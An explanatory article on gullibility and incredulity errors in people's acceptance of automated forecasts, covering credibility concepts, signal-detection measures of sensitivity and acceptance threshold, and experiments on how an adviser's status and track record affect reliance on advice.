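# Gullibility errors: why people accept inaccurate automated forecasts, and how information about a tool affects them

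## What a gullibility error is

A gullibility error is the mistake of judging a computer product credible when it is not. Suppose a school official must decide in the evening whether to close the district's schools the next day, under a rule that six inches of snow closes them. An automated forecast predicts two inches because the program has miscalculated. The weather data it used point to heavy snow, and the official could open those data on the same screen. The official believes the forecast and keeps the schools open, and eight inches fall overnight. If the official had instead rejected an accurate forecast of eight inches, believing that computers always exaggerate, that would have been the opposite mistake, an incredulity error.

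The school setting comes from Short's (2026) master's thesis in psychology, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. The two terms are older. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) discussed both in a general account of why people believe computers, citing earlier work on automation. Marketing and popular culture had long presented computerized weather prediction, car diagnosis and even dating as more dependable than the human versions, but Tseng and Fogg, writing when the web was new, thought computers might soon lose this reputation.

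### Credibility, trust, reliance and reliability

Four words recur in this research, and their usage varies among authors. Credibility means believability, which psychology and communication treat as a perception, so two people can find the same forecast more or less credible without either misreporting.

Trust is the user's attitude towards the tool, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability or to delegate. Metzger and Flanagin (2015) distinguish trust from credibility in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*. They define trust as confidence that another party will act in one's interest, whereas a credibility judgement usually also considers the source's expertise or the accuracy of the information. For example, someone may trust a friend but doubt her snow forecast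 because she knows little about the weather.

Reliance, which Short calls dependence, is how often or how far a user's decisions follow the tool. It tends to correlate loosely with trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system, and Short cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which better reliability raised trust by about twice as much as it raised dependence. A study that measures only trust or only reliance therefore does not establish the other.

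A tool's reliability is the share of cases in which following it leads to the correct decision, so it depends on the decision as well as on the forecasts. Short gives the example of two snowfall forecasts that are both two inches too low. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, a district that closes its schools at six inches correctly keeps them open. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the same district wrongly keeps them open. If the district closed its schools at four inches instead, the first forecast would lead to the wrong decision and the second to the right one.

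### Tseng and Fogg's account

Tseng and Fogg say that perceived credibility has two main components: trustworthiness, which means that the source seems well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased, and expertise, which means that it seems knowledgeable and competent. An information kiosk that lists only the restaurants that pay its owner lacks trustworthiness, even if its database is good. A spell-checker that flags correct words lacks expertise, even if users don't doubt its intentions.

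Tseng and Fogg then sort credibility by where the belief comes from. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source. For example, people expect friends to tell the truth and car salespeople to distort it. Tseng and Fogg found no solid support for the claim, made by many writers, that people presume computers to be more credible than humans, and some studies pointed the other way. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through a prize, a title, a favourable test in a consumer magazine or a link from another website. In one experiment they cite, people found a technology more credible when it was labelled a "specialist" than when the same technology was labelled a "generalist". Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, and laboratory studies had found that cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy. Experienced credibility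 comes from first-hand use, as when a runner learns over some months that a heart-rate monitor is accurate.

Forecasting research has mostly used two of these types of credibility. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) contrasts experienced credibility, which is based on a source's past accuracy, with presumed credibility, which is based on its status. Status here includes some of what Tseng and Fogg called reputed credibility, since they gave an official title as an example of a third party's endorsement.

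The errors come from crossing two questions: whether the product deserves belief, and whether the user believes it.

| | User judges it credible | User judges it not credible |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves belief | Correct acceptance | Incredulity error |
| It does not deserve belief | Gullibility error | Correct rejection |

Tseng and Fogg insist that credibility is a quality users perceive and does not reside in the product. Yet they define a gullibility error as perceiving a product to be credible when it "is not credible". If credibility is only a perception, users cannot be wrong about it, a difficulty Tseng and Fogg do not address. The rows of their table must refer to some property of the product. Later authors supply one and often call it trustworthiness, which is confusing because Tseng and Fogg used that word for a product's apparent good intentions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration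 in XAI*, it covers the system's competence and reliability. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes trust as calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds it leads to misuse, and trust that falls short leads to disuse. These mismatches are closely related to the two errors but can vary in degree, which suits a tool that is right 70% of the time and so fits neither row of the table neatly.

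Tseng and Fogg also thought that different people lean towards different errors. People who lack expertise in a subject, face an unfamiliar task, or have already failed at a task on their own seem less willing or able to doubt a computer that offers help. Experts judge more strictly and may reject something useful. Metzger and Flanagin report a compatible pattern for websites, where people who know the topic use more cues and rely less on visual appeal. These claims are plausible, but they mostly concern how much people believe rather than how often they are wrong. A surgeon who gives a poor surgical simulator a low rating has not made an incredulity error. Showing that experts lean towards incredulity would require giving them good and bad products and seeing how well they tell the two apart, a problem that signal detection measures address. Tseng and Fogg themselves called the research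 limited, and early findings conflicted on whether understanding how a tool works makes it more or less credible.

They argued that schools and librarians were already teaching people to avoid gullibility, while nobody outside the industry was trying to reduce incredulity. They therefore challenged designers to reduce incredulity errors without increasing gullibility errors. That condition matters more than the aim, because anyone could eliminate incredulity errors by persuading users to believe everything.

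### The tool and the single forecast

Tseng and Fogg's definition concerns a product, whereas much later work concerns a single piece of advice. Metzger and Flanagin use Wikipedia to show how judgements at different levels may conflict: a reader can judge the site as a whole, a particular entry, or the people who wrote it. Similarly, a user can be right that a snowfall model is good but wrong to believe its forecast for tonight.

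The same behaviour can even be judged good at one level and bad at the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from a model that was right on 75% of trials. Trials were sorted into four categories by whether the advice was correct and whether the participant followed it. This is Tseng and Fogg's table with a single piece of advice in place of the product and behaviour in place of belief. Average rates of appropriate response (following correct advice or overriding wrong advice) ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four conditions. Someone who followed all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%, higher than every group's average, but would also have accepted every error.

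Researchers disagree about whether a user who accepts everything an accurate system recommends is relying on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that such users are merely complying, and that appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two standards that they think the literature conflates. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the user accepts advice that proves correct and rejects advice that proves wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the user defers to whichever party, human or machine, is expected to do better. They object to the outcome standard because it judges a choice by something nobody knew at the time. This is a good objection when the purpose is to judge people, but a weaker one when an experimenter wants to count how many bad forecasts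 users accepted, and the two purposes are worth keeping separate in the cases that follow.

### Four cases that test the definition

A forecast gives a 10% chance of rain. A reader believes it, leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet. There is no gullibility error here, or at least the rain is no evidence of one. If the forecasts are sound, then out of a hundred days with a 10% forecast about ten will be wet, and a reader who never carries an umbrella on such days will be soaked about ten times while believing nothing false. Now suppose that it rains on forty of the hundred. The forecasts were badly off, and a reader who took the 10% at face value was wrong to do so on all hundred days, including the sixty dry ones. With forecasts of probability, the error lies in believing the wrong chance, and usually only a run of cases can reveal it. (A reader who takes "10%" to mean "it will not rain"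 has made some other mistake, which is hardly the forecast's fault.)

Suppose that following the snowfall model has led to the right decision on 95 nights in a hundred, that the official's own guesses manage 70, and that tonight the model is wrong. The official is right to trust the tool in general, but whether believing tonight's forecast counts as a gullibility error should depend on whether any available information could have exposed the mistake. Short distinguishes errors that arise because weather is noisy from errors that arise because an algorithm miscalculates. When the weather turns out differently, the underlying data agree with the forecast, so checking them would have confirmed the official's belief. After a miscalculation, the data and the forecast disagree. The official in the opening example could easily have checked such data, so the belief was an error and not just bad luck.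 Experiments rarely make this distinction. They count every wrong forecast that a participant accepts, which is a reasonable proxy when comparing groups that saw the same forecasts, but a poor basis for calling any one participant gullible.

Believing a worthless tool is a gullibility error even when its forecast turns out to be correct, and the lucky result makes the user more likely to repeat the error. Önkal and colleagues point out that a short run of accurate stock forecasts, which luck can produce, may inflate a source's credibility. A program that guesses at random whether a price will rise or fall has one chance in 32 of being right five times running, so among 320 such programs about ten will have a perfect record. A tool deserves belief only if it improves on what the user could have known without it, and being right most of the time does not show that it does. If heavy snow falls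 on five days in a hundred, a program that always predicts a light dusting supports the right decision on the other 95, but an official who relies on it would lose nothing by switching it off.

In the last case, a user accepts a forecast without checking it because checking would take more time than it saves on average. Suppose that a check takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one, that one forecast in twenty is wrong, and that acting on a wrong forecast wastes an hour. Skipping the check loses three minutes on average, so the user should skip it, knowing that some of the forecasts they act on will be wrong. This is not a gullibility error, because the user relies on the forecast without much belief in it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance from belief. It defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker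 follows the recommendation, and treats difficulty in telling signals apart or forming accurate beliefs as a separate source of loss. The benchmark for both is the payoff that a rational decision-maker could expect in the same task.

The time a check takes does not always justify skipping it, however. Metzger and Flanagin cite studies in which internet users said that they verified information only rarely or occasionally, and then by the least laborious means. Some of that is a sensible way to save effort. But if an error in the example wasted ten hours, skipping the check would lose thirty minutes on average, while checking would take ten. A user who still skipped it because the tool seemed to err only once in two hundred forecasts would be reasoning correctly from a wrong error rate, and believing that rate is a gullibility error about the tool.

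### Automation bias, overreliance and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to a gullibility error but is not itself one. Short, following Parasuraman and Riley, connects it with high dependence and with causes such as mental shortcuts and a failure to monitor the system. People with this bias typically react late, or not at all, when the automation fails. An operator who has stopped watching the display may have no opinion about the current reading, and a person must hold an opinion to be gullible. Tseng and Fogg's own account has a similar difficulty, because they say that credibility does not matter when users never consider that the computer could be wrong, as with a pocket calculator. This excludes what many people would regard as the purest form of blind faith.

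Overreliance is defined by what a user does. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* it means accepting incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as changing a correct decision after receiving wrong advice. A user who had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice, and sticks to it, counts only under the broad definition, so rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable. Neither definition requires the user to believe the advice. Someone who accepts wrong advice because checking it is too much work overrelies by the broad definition, even without believing it. An official who believes an inaccurate forecast but acts against it, closing the schools because the heating has failed, does not overrely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't count overreliance errors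 and test only whether a person does better with the AI than alone. If the AI is accurate enough, a person can pass that test while accepting every error it makes.

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. It is a mistake only if the algorithm does not deserve the extra weight. The tendency is not universal. Önkal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users preferred forecasts labelled "expert" to identical forecasts they believed a computer had generated. Someone may trust a computer less than a human adviser and still trust it too much.

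### Gullibility as a trait

A gullibility error does not imply that the person who makes it is gullible, or even especially inclined to trust. Careful people make these errors, and a person who believes everything makes none as long as the tools are accurate. Automation researchers call a person's general inclination to trust their "propensity to trust". *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a model in which this propensity affects both how much a person trusts at the start and how strongly other factors then change that trust.

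The distinction matters because there is a serious case that people in general are not gullible. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) argues against the old idea that humans are "strongly gullible", meaning prone to accept harmful messages out of undue deference. Communication lasts only if receivers benefit from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, so they should have ways of filtering it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues had earlier described a set of mental mechanisms for doing this, which they called "epistemic vigilance", in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Mercier concludes from the experimental evidence that these mechanisms work well, and that people check a message against what they already believe and adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill.

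Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier's later book, agrees that others have greatly exaggerated the average person's gullibility, but the reviewer is much less persuaded by the further claim that deception is therefore rare and seldom succeeds.

For automated forecasts, the dispute about deception matters less than what information people's vigilance can draw on. The claim that a dictator can teleport contradicts nearly everything a listener knows, but a forecast of either two or eight inches of snow in January contradicts nothing they know. If the tool also has a good reputation and a good record, a person whose vigilance works perfectly will believe the wrong number as readily as the right one, unless something else on the screen reveals the error.

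## How to tell greater acceptance from poorer error detection

Suppose a district adds a new panel to its snowfall display, and its officials then accept more bad forecasts. The panel may have made bad forecasts harder to recognise, in which case it has done harm. Or the officials may have become more willing to accept all forecasts, while recognising bad ones as well as before. In that case the panel may have helped, because good forecasts usually outnumber bad ones. Neither the number of accepted forecasts nor the number of accepted errors is enough to tell which happened.

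### What the usual measures miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experimental papers, eight of which measured the agreement rate, the share of a user's decisions that match the tool's advice. This rate rises when users accept more good forecasts, more bad ones or both, and it includes cases in which the user would have reached the same answer alone. Eight of the 22 measured how often users changed their first decision after seeing the advice. This excludes coincidental agreement but still counts changes for the better and for the worse together. The most common measure, used in 16 papers, was the accuracy of final decisions, which can improve while users get worse at spotting errors.

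For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer's work of 1997. The user makes an estimate, sees the tool's, and then gives a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An official who first expects four inches of snow, sees a forecast of eight and settles on six has moved halfway to the forecast and scores 0.5. A score of zero means the official ignored the forecast, and a score of one means the official adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites a mean of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help.

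Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it can be unstable when the two are close. For example, an official who guesses 7.9 inches, sees a forecast of 8 and ends on 8.2 scores 3. It is still a better measure than the distance between the final estimate and the tool's, because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final estimate can be close to the model's for different reasons. Weight of advice is high for someone who moved a long way towards the model and low for someone who was already near it and stayed put.

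The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was good enough to justify that weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that if people combine two estimates according to how precise they think each is, a weight of 0.5 means they consider the advice as precise as their own guess, and a weight of 0.75 means they consider it three times as precise. The weight can therefore rise because users think the tool is more precise or because they think their own guesses are less so. An official who moves halfway towards both a good forecast and a bad one has a weight of 0.5 each time. Separate averages for good and bad forecasts would show that the official treats them alike, but a single average would not.

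Trust ratings are even less closely tied to the individual forecast. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. For each prediction, they rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between .87 and .93, so participants hardly distinguished them. At the end, participants also filled in a 30-item general trust questionnaire. They had seen different sets of cases, some with more AI errors than others. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the case-by-case trust ratings but only 0.2% in the questionnaire scores. Researchers who used only the questionnaire could easily have concluded that the quality of the predictions made no difference.

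### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they give one answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect an AI's errors.

Suppose every forecast looks suspicious to the user to some degree. Bad forecasts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some good forecasts look odd and some bad ones look normal. The user accepts only forecasts that look less suspicious than a limit called the acceptance threshold. If the threshold rises, the user accepts more good forecasts and more bad ones. Sensitivity to forecast error depends on how far apart the two groups are. In the standard model, both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective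 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, d' ("d prime"), as the distance between their means in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the user cannot tell the groups apart.

Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but two acceptance rates are enough to calculate the distance:

d' = z(share of good forecasts accepted) − z(share of bad forecasts accepted)

The function z gives the point on a bell curve that has a given share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) is 0. The other values needed here are z(70%) = 0.52, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(30%) = −0.52.

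The response bias c measures the threshold and is calculated from the same two rates. It equals minus the average of their z values, and is positive for users who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it.

### An example with 100 forecasts

A tool issues 80 good forecasts and 20 bad ones. At first the user accepts 70% of the good and 30% of the bad. The user therefore accepts 56 good forecasts and rejects 14 bad ones, so 70 of the 100 judgements are correct. The 6 bad forecasts the user accepts are gullibility errors. d' is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05.

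Now suppose the user becomes more willing to accept forecasts but no worse at telling good ones from bad. If the user accepts 90% of the good forecasts, keeping d' at 1.05 requires a z of 1.28 − 1.05 = 0.23 for the bad forecasts, which means accepting 59% of them. Gullibility errors double to about 12, but correct judgements rise to about 80.

If the user instead accepts 90% of the good forecasts and 80% of the bad ones, d' drops to about 0.44. The user now accepts 16 bad forecasts but makes 76 correct judgements, six more than at the start.

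| | At first | Only the threshold moves | Sensitivity falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts accepted | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad forecasts accepted | 30% | 59% | 80% |
| d' | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Response bias c | 0 | −0.76 | −1.06 |
| Bad forecasts accepted (of 20) | 6 | about 12 | 16 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 70 | about 80 | 76 |

An experimenter who measured only accuracy would record an improvement in both cases, even though d' fell by more than half in one of them. Counting gullibility errors doesn't help much either. With a d' of 1.05, the user can make at most about 82 correct judgements, by accepting 97% of the good forecasts and 79% of the bad. That produces about 16 gullibility errors, as many as the user with the lower sensitivity makes. The only difference is that the user with the higher sensitivity accepts 77 good forecasts and the other accepts 72.

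In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements about skin lesions, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other material. When users' own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages imply a d' of about 0.43, almost the same as that of the imaginary user who accepts 90% of accurate forecasts and 80% of inaccurate ones. The comparison is rough, because the imaginary user's rates cover all forecasts and not only disagreements, but it suggests that people who rarely accept advice can be about as poor at telling good advice from bad as people who usually accept it.

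Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 53% when it was wrong. This implies a d' of about 0.48, hardly better than for people who received advice, yet the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary advice to both poor discrimination and too little reliance. On these averages, the tie-breakers did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, although better discrimination would also have helped.

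### When one error costs more than the other

Keeping schools open in heavy snow is usually worse than closing them on a clear day. Suppose that accepting a bad forecast carries a penalty of five points and rejecting a good one carries a penalty of one. The user in the example at first accepts 6 bad forecasts and rejects 24 good ones, for a total penalty of 54. After the threshold moves, the total is about 67, and if sensitivity falls too, it is 88. The starting position therefore has the lowest penalty of the three, even though it has the fewest correct judgements. Rejecting every forecast would give a penalty of 80, which is lower than the total for the user with reduced sensitivity.

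The best threshold follows from the two costs. If p is the probability that a forecast is bad, accepting it costs p × (cost of wrong acceptance) on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × (cost of wrong rejection). Accepting is cheaper when

p < cost of wrong rejection / (cost of wrong rejection + cost of wrong acceptance)

With costs of one and five, the limit is 1/6. With equal costs it is 1/2, so a user who only wants to be right as often as possible should accept even forecasts that look quite doubtful. In the example, 20% of all forecasts are bad, which is more than 1/6, so a user who can't tell good from bad should reject them all. A user with a d' of 1.05 can do better by accepting only forecasts that look less than 1/6 likely to be bad. This user would accept about 62% of the good forecasts and 23% of the bad, at a cost of about 53. The user who started at 70% and 30% was already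 close to the best possible result, and any intervention that "increased trust" would have made it worse.

The rule assumes that rejecting a bad forecast leads to the right decision, which is true if there are only two options and the user takes the other one. The harm from an error also depends on what the forecast predicts. An official who wrongly accepts a forecast of two inches of snow sends buses out in a storm, whereas one who wrongly accepts a forecast of eight inches cancels a day of lessons unnecessarily. The official should therefore be more reluctant to accept the forecast of two inches, even if both forecasts come from the same tool and are equally likely to be wrong.

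Whether Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking procedure is better than ordinary advice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so in every 100 cases the procedure prevented about eight rejections of good advice and added nearly three acceptances of bad advice. If accepting bad advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the procedure does more harm overall than ordinary advice, even though it is more accurate.

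### Matching reliance to reliability

*Trust in automation* (2004) starts from the problem that people fail to rely on automation appropriately, and Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) discuss ways of calibrating their trust. A common recommendation is that people should trust a tool as much as it deserves. This is sensible advice about belief, because people who use a tool that is right 70% of the time should believe that it is. But it doesn't imply that they should act on the tool's advice 70% of the time.

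The weaker of the two tools in Short's snowfall experiments was 70% reliable. In a decision with two options, a user who always follows such a tool is right 70% of the time. A user who matches its reliability, following it on a random 70% of occasions and doing the opposite on the rest, is right 58% of the time. That total comes from following good advice (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) and rejecting bad advice (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). With a 90% reliable tool, always following gives 90% accuracy and matching gives 82%.

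Users could rely on their own judgement on the remaining occasions, instead of doing the opposite of what the tool advises. This helps only if their judgement is right more often than the tool, and in that case they should rely on it every time. In general, when users cannot tell good advice from bad, each additional piece of advice they follow changes the expected result by the same amount, so the best policy is to follow all of it or none. If some errors do more harm than others, that can change which of the two policies is better, but it cannot make a random mixture better than both.

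When 70% of a tool's recommendations are good, following 70% of them is ideal only if the user picks the good ones. Out of 100 recommendations, a user who follows the 70 good ones and rejects the 30 bad ones is right every time. A user who also follows 70, but includes all 30 bad ones, is right only 40 times, even though both users' reliance rates match the tool's reliability.

Experiments suggest that under-using a tool hurts performance most when the tool is reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants tended to give too little weight to aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. This hardly mattered with the 60% aid, because an ideal user would also have given it little weight, but participants fell far short of the ideal with the more reliable aids. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern with 127 participants. Schuler and Yang followed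 41 people who used an imperfect aid to detect threats while also doing a tracking task. Over four periods, participants depended on the aid more and scored higher, and many came to use it in an all-or-nothing way. Practice at the tasks may explain part of the higher scores, but the change in strategy is mathematically sound for people who cannot tell which advice is wrong.

Even a correct belief about reliability may not help people find errors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a study by Merritt and colleagues of how people adjusted their trust in an aid and their perception of its reliability as its actual reliability changed. Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that these adjustments predicted how well people identified the aid's failures. A user who knows that three forecasts in ten are bad knows how suspicious to be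 in general, but that knowledge alone gives them no reason to suspect one forecast more than another.

### Which experiments can detect a loss of sensitivity

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying a tool's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. If people follow a 90% reliable tool more often than a 70% reliable one, they have noticed a difference between the tools, but they may not have recognised any bad forecasts from either.

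Comparing ratings with performance has a similar limitation if the researcher compares only averages. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* measured calibration as the gap between participants' ratings and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw. It found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though its models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates. Someone who rated every prediction at 80 out of 100, when 12 of the 15 were correct, would have no gap but also no sensitivity to errors. To detect sensitivity, a researcher would have to check whether the same person gave lower ratings to the wrong predictions than to the correct ones.

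An experiment on acceptance needs both good and bad forecasts and must report the acceptance rate for each, whether it tests an explanation, a warning or a track record. Twenty of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a two-step design, in which participants decide, see the advice and decide again. Many reported how often participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often participants who were initially right resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Either rate alone could change because participants' threshold for accepting advice moved. In a two-way decision, the sum of the two rates' z values is d', which measures how well participants distinguished correct from wrong advice when it disagreed with their first decision.

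The two-step design provides little information about people who had already made the tool's mistake before seeing its advice. It also changes the behavior being studied, because people who commit to an answer first are less likely to accept wrong advice, according to earlier work cited in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Researchers can instead compare people who see the advice with a separate group who do not, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case, and only 30% of the advised group do, Berger and colleagues count the advice as accepted in a quarter of potential disagreements. This method gives an acceptance rate for the group but not for any individual.

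Averaging acceptance rates across people can make their sensitivity look lower than it is. Suppose that one user accepts 90% of good forecasts and 59% of bad ones, while another accepts 41% and 10%. Both have a d' of 1.05, but their average rates, 65.5% and 34.5%, give a d' of about 0.8. An intervention that makes some people more trusting and others less so could therefore seem to make people worse at telling good forecasts from bad, even if no one's ability changed. Calculating d' for each participant avoids this problem, but it requires enough bad forecasts per person, and reliable tools produce few.

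With a 90% reliable tool, 20 trials contain only two bad forecasts. A participant who accepts neither or both has an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction that adds half a response to the count and one to the number of trials. With this correction, accepting none, one or both of the bad forecasts gives a rate of 17%, 50% or 83%. Each additional acceptance lowers d' by almost 1, more than the loss of sensitivity in the 100-forecast example. Even with 20 bad forecasts, the fall from 1.05 to 0.44 in a single person could easily be chance, so such experiments need many participants as well as many bad forecasts.

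*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares how much people lose through poor discrimination with how much they lose by relying on the AI too often or too rarely. It calculates what an ideal decision-maker would earn while following the AI as often as the participants did. If participants earn less than this, they followed the AI in the wrong cases.

The paper applies this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Choosing poorly which of its answers to accept hurt it far more. The main calculation overstates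 how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because it treats the outcome of every case in the data as predictable, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusion. Persuading these participants to trust the AI a little less would have improved their performance very little unless they could also tell which of its answers were wrong.

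## How reputation and track record change the acceptance of forecasts

Suppose a national weather service gives the district's snowfall tool an award. The officials might stop looking closely at its forecasts and miss a miscalculation they would have caught before. They might instead start to expect perfection and stop trusting the tool the first time it is wrong. Or they might accept more of its forecasts, good and bad, but still distinguish between the two as well as before. Most experiments on reputation cannot detect a loss of this sensitivity, because they measure how much people use advice but not whether they use good advice more than bad.

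### An adviser's status and past accuracy

In four experiments on stock-price forecasting, Önkal and colleagues varied an adviser's status (presumed credibility), past accuracy (experienced credibility) or both. Participants looked at 30 weeks of prices for an unnamed company on the Istanbul stock exchange, predicted the next week's price, saw the adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. They did this for 12 stocks without learning any of the outcomes. Within each experiment, every group received the same advice, so any difference between groups came from what people believed about its source.

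Önkal and colleagues tested the effect of a source's status on 93 business students in Turkey. One group read that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst, another read that it came from a taxi driver, and the rest read nothing about the source. (Turkish taxi drivers often talk about the economy and the markets, so the label was more plausible than it may sound.) On average, students moved 47% of the way towards the analyst's forecasts, 24% towards the taxi driver's and 40% towards the unlabelled ones. Önkal and colleagues conclude that low status reduces the influence of advice but high status does not increase it, possibly because people presume that a forecast on a screen is sound unless something suggests otherwise. The analyst had significantly more influence than the taxi driver. But the evidence that the taxi driver had less influence than an unlabelled source is weak,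 because only one measure of how much students revised their forecasts showed a statistically significant difference.

In the experiment on past accuracy, 107 students from the same course first studied 12 other stocks. Some saw forecasts that had missed the actual price by 2.9% on average, some saw forecasts that had missed by 14.9%, and some saw no forecasts. All then received advice that missed by 9.1%. Students who had seen the accurate record moved their own forecasts 42% of the way towards the advice, compared with 18% in both of the other groups. A good record seems to have increased the advice's influence here, but a poor record does not seem to have reduced it, which is the reverse of the pattern for status.

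This contrast may be due more to the comparison groups than to any difference between status and accuracy. The gap between the high and low groups was almost the same in both experiments, at 23 percentage points for status and 24 for past accuracy. But the group that knew nothing about the source moved 40% of the way in the status experiment and only 18% in the accuracy experiment, on the same stocks. If 40% were the right baseline for both, a good record would barely increase a source's influence and a poor one would greatly reduce it. The students who moved only 18% had already studied 12 price charts and their outcomes without an adviser, which may have made them more willing to rely on their own judgment.

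The averages for past accuracy are also sensitive to how the weight of advice is calculated. Önkal and colleagues report a second version that ignores whether people moved toward or away from the advice, and on it the three groups scored 0.44, 0.42 and 0.39, with no significant difference. The two versions can differ only if some people moved away from the advice, and a few such moves can change the average a lot when the first guess was already close to the advice. The size of the revisions is a more stable measure. Students changed their forecasts by an average of 4.4% after the accurate record, 2.9% after the inaccurate one and 2.8% with no record.

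Two more experiments combined the labels with the records. One tested 65 students, and the other tested 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice. Their average weights of advice were as follows.

| Source of the advice | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, accurate record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst, inaccurate record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver, accurate record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
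| Taxi driver, inaccurate record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For the students, only the record had a significant effect. They may still have considered status, since they gave the analyst 0.15 more weight than the taxi driver when the record was accurate, but groups of 16 to 18 people are too small to show whether such a difference is real. For the professionals, status and record each had a significant effect of about 0.1. The professionals gave a weight of 0.36 to an analyst whose price ranges had contained the true price only twice in 12 attempts, while students gave the same source less than half as much. The professionals' weight looks like a gullibility error about the analyst, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the results cover how far people moved, not whether they ended up closer to the true price. The averages also exclude the 28% of professionals' revisions that overshot the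 advice or moved away from it.

All four experiments concern acceptance. People who have seen an accurate record move further towards mediocre advice, which could lead to a gullibility error, but this does not show that they have become worse at recognising bad forecasts. Testing that would require comparing the weights each group gave to the most and least accurate of the 12 forecasts. The design does illustrate one danger of track records, because the source that had missed by 2.9% went on to miss by 9.1%, and participants could not discover that its error had roughly tripled without seeing the outcomes.

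### Labels with nothing behind them

People can believe a prediction because of its supposed source, even when it is made up. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants first filled in sham questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. The estimated validity rating for an AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7 in the statistical model's reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree who had received good news. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI.

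Whether a prediction was favourable affected how valid people thought it was more than its supposed source did. People who received unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than people who received favourable ones, whatever the supposed source. This suggests that a source seems credible partly because its message is welcome. An official may, for example, find a forecast more credible because it predicts that schools won't need to close.

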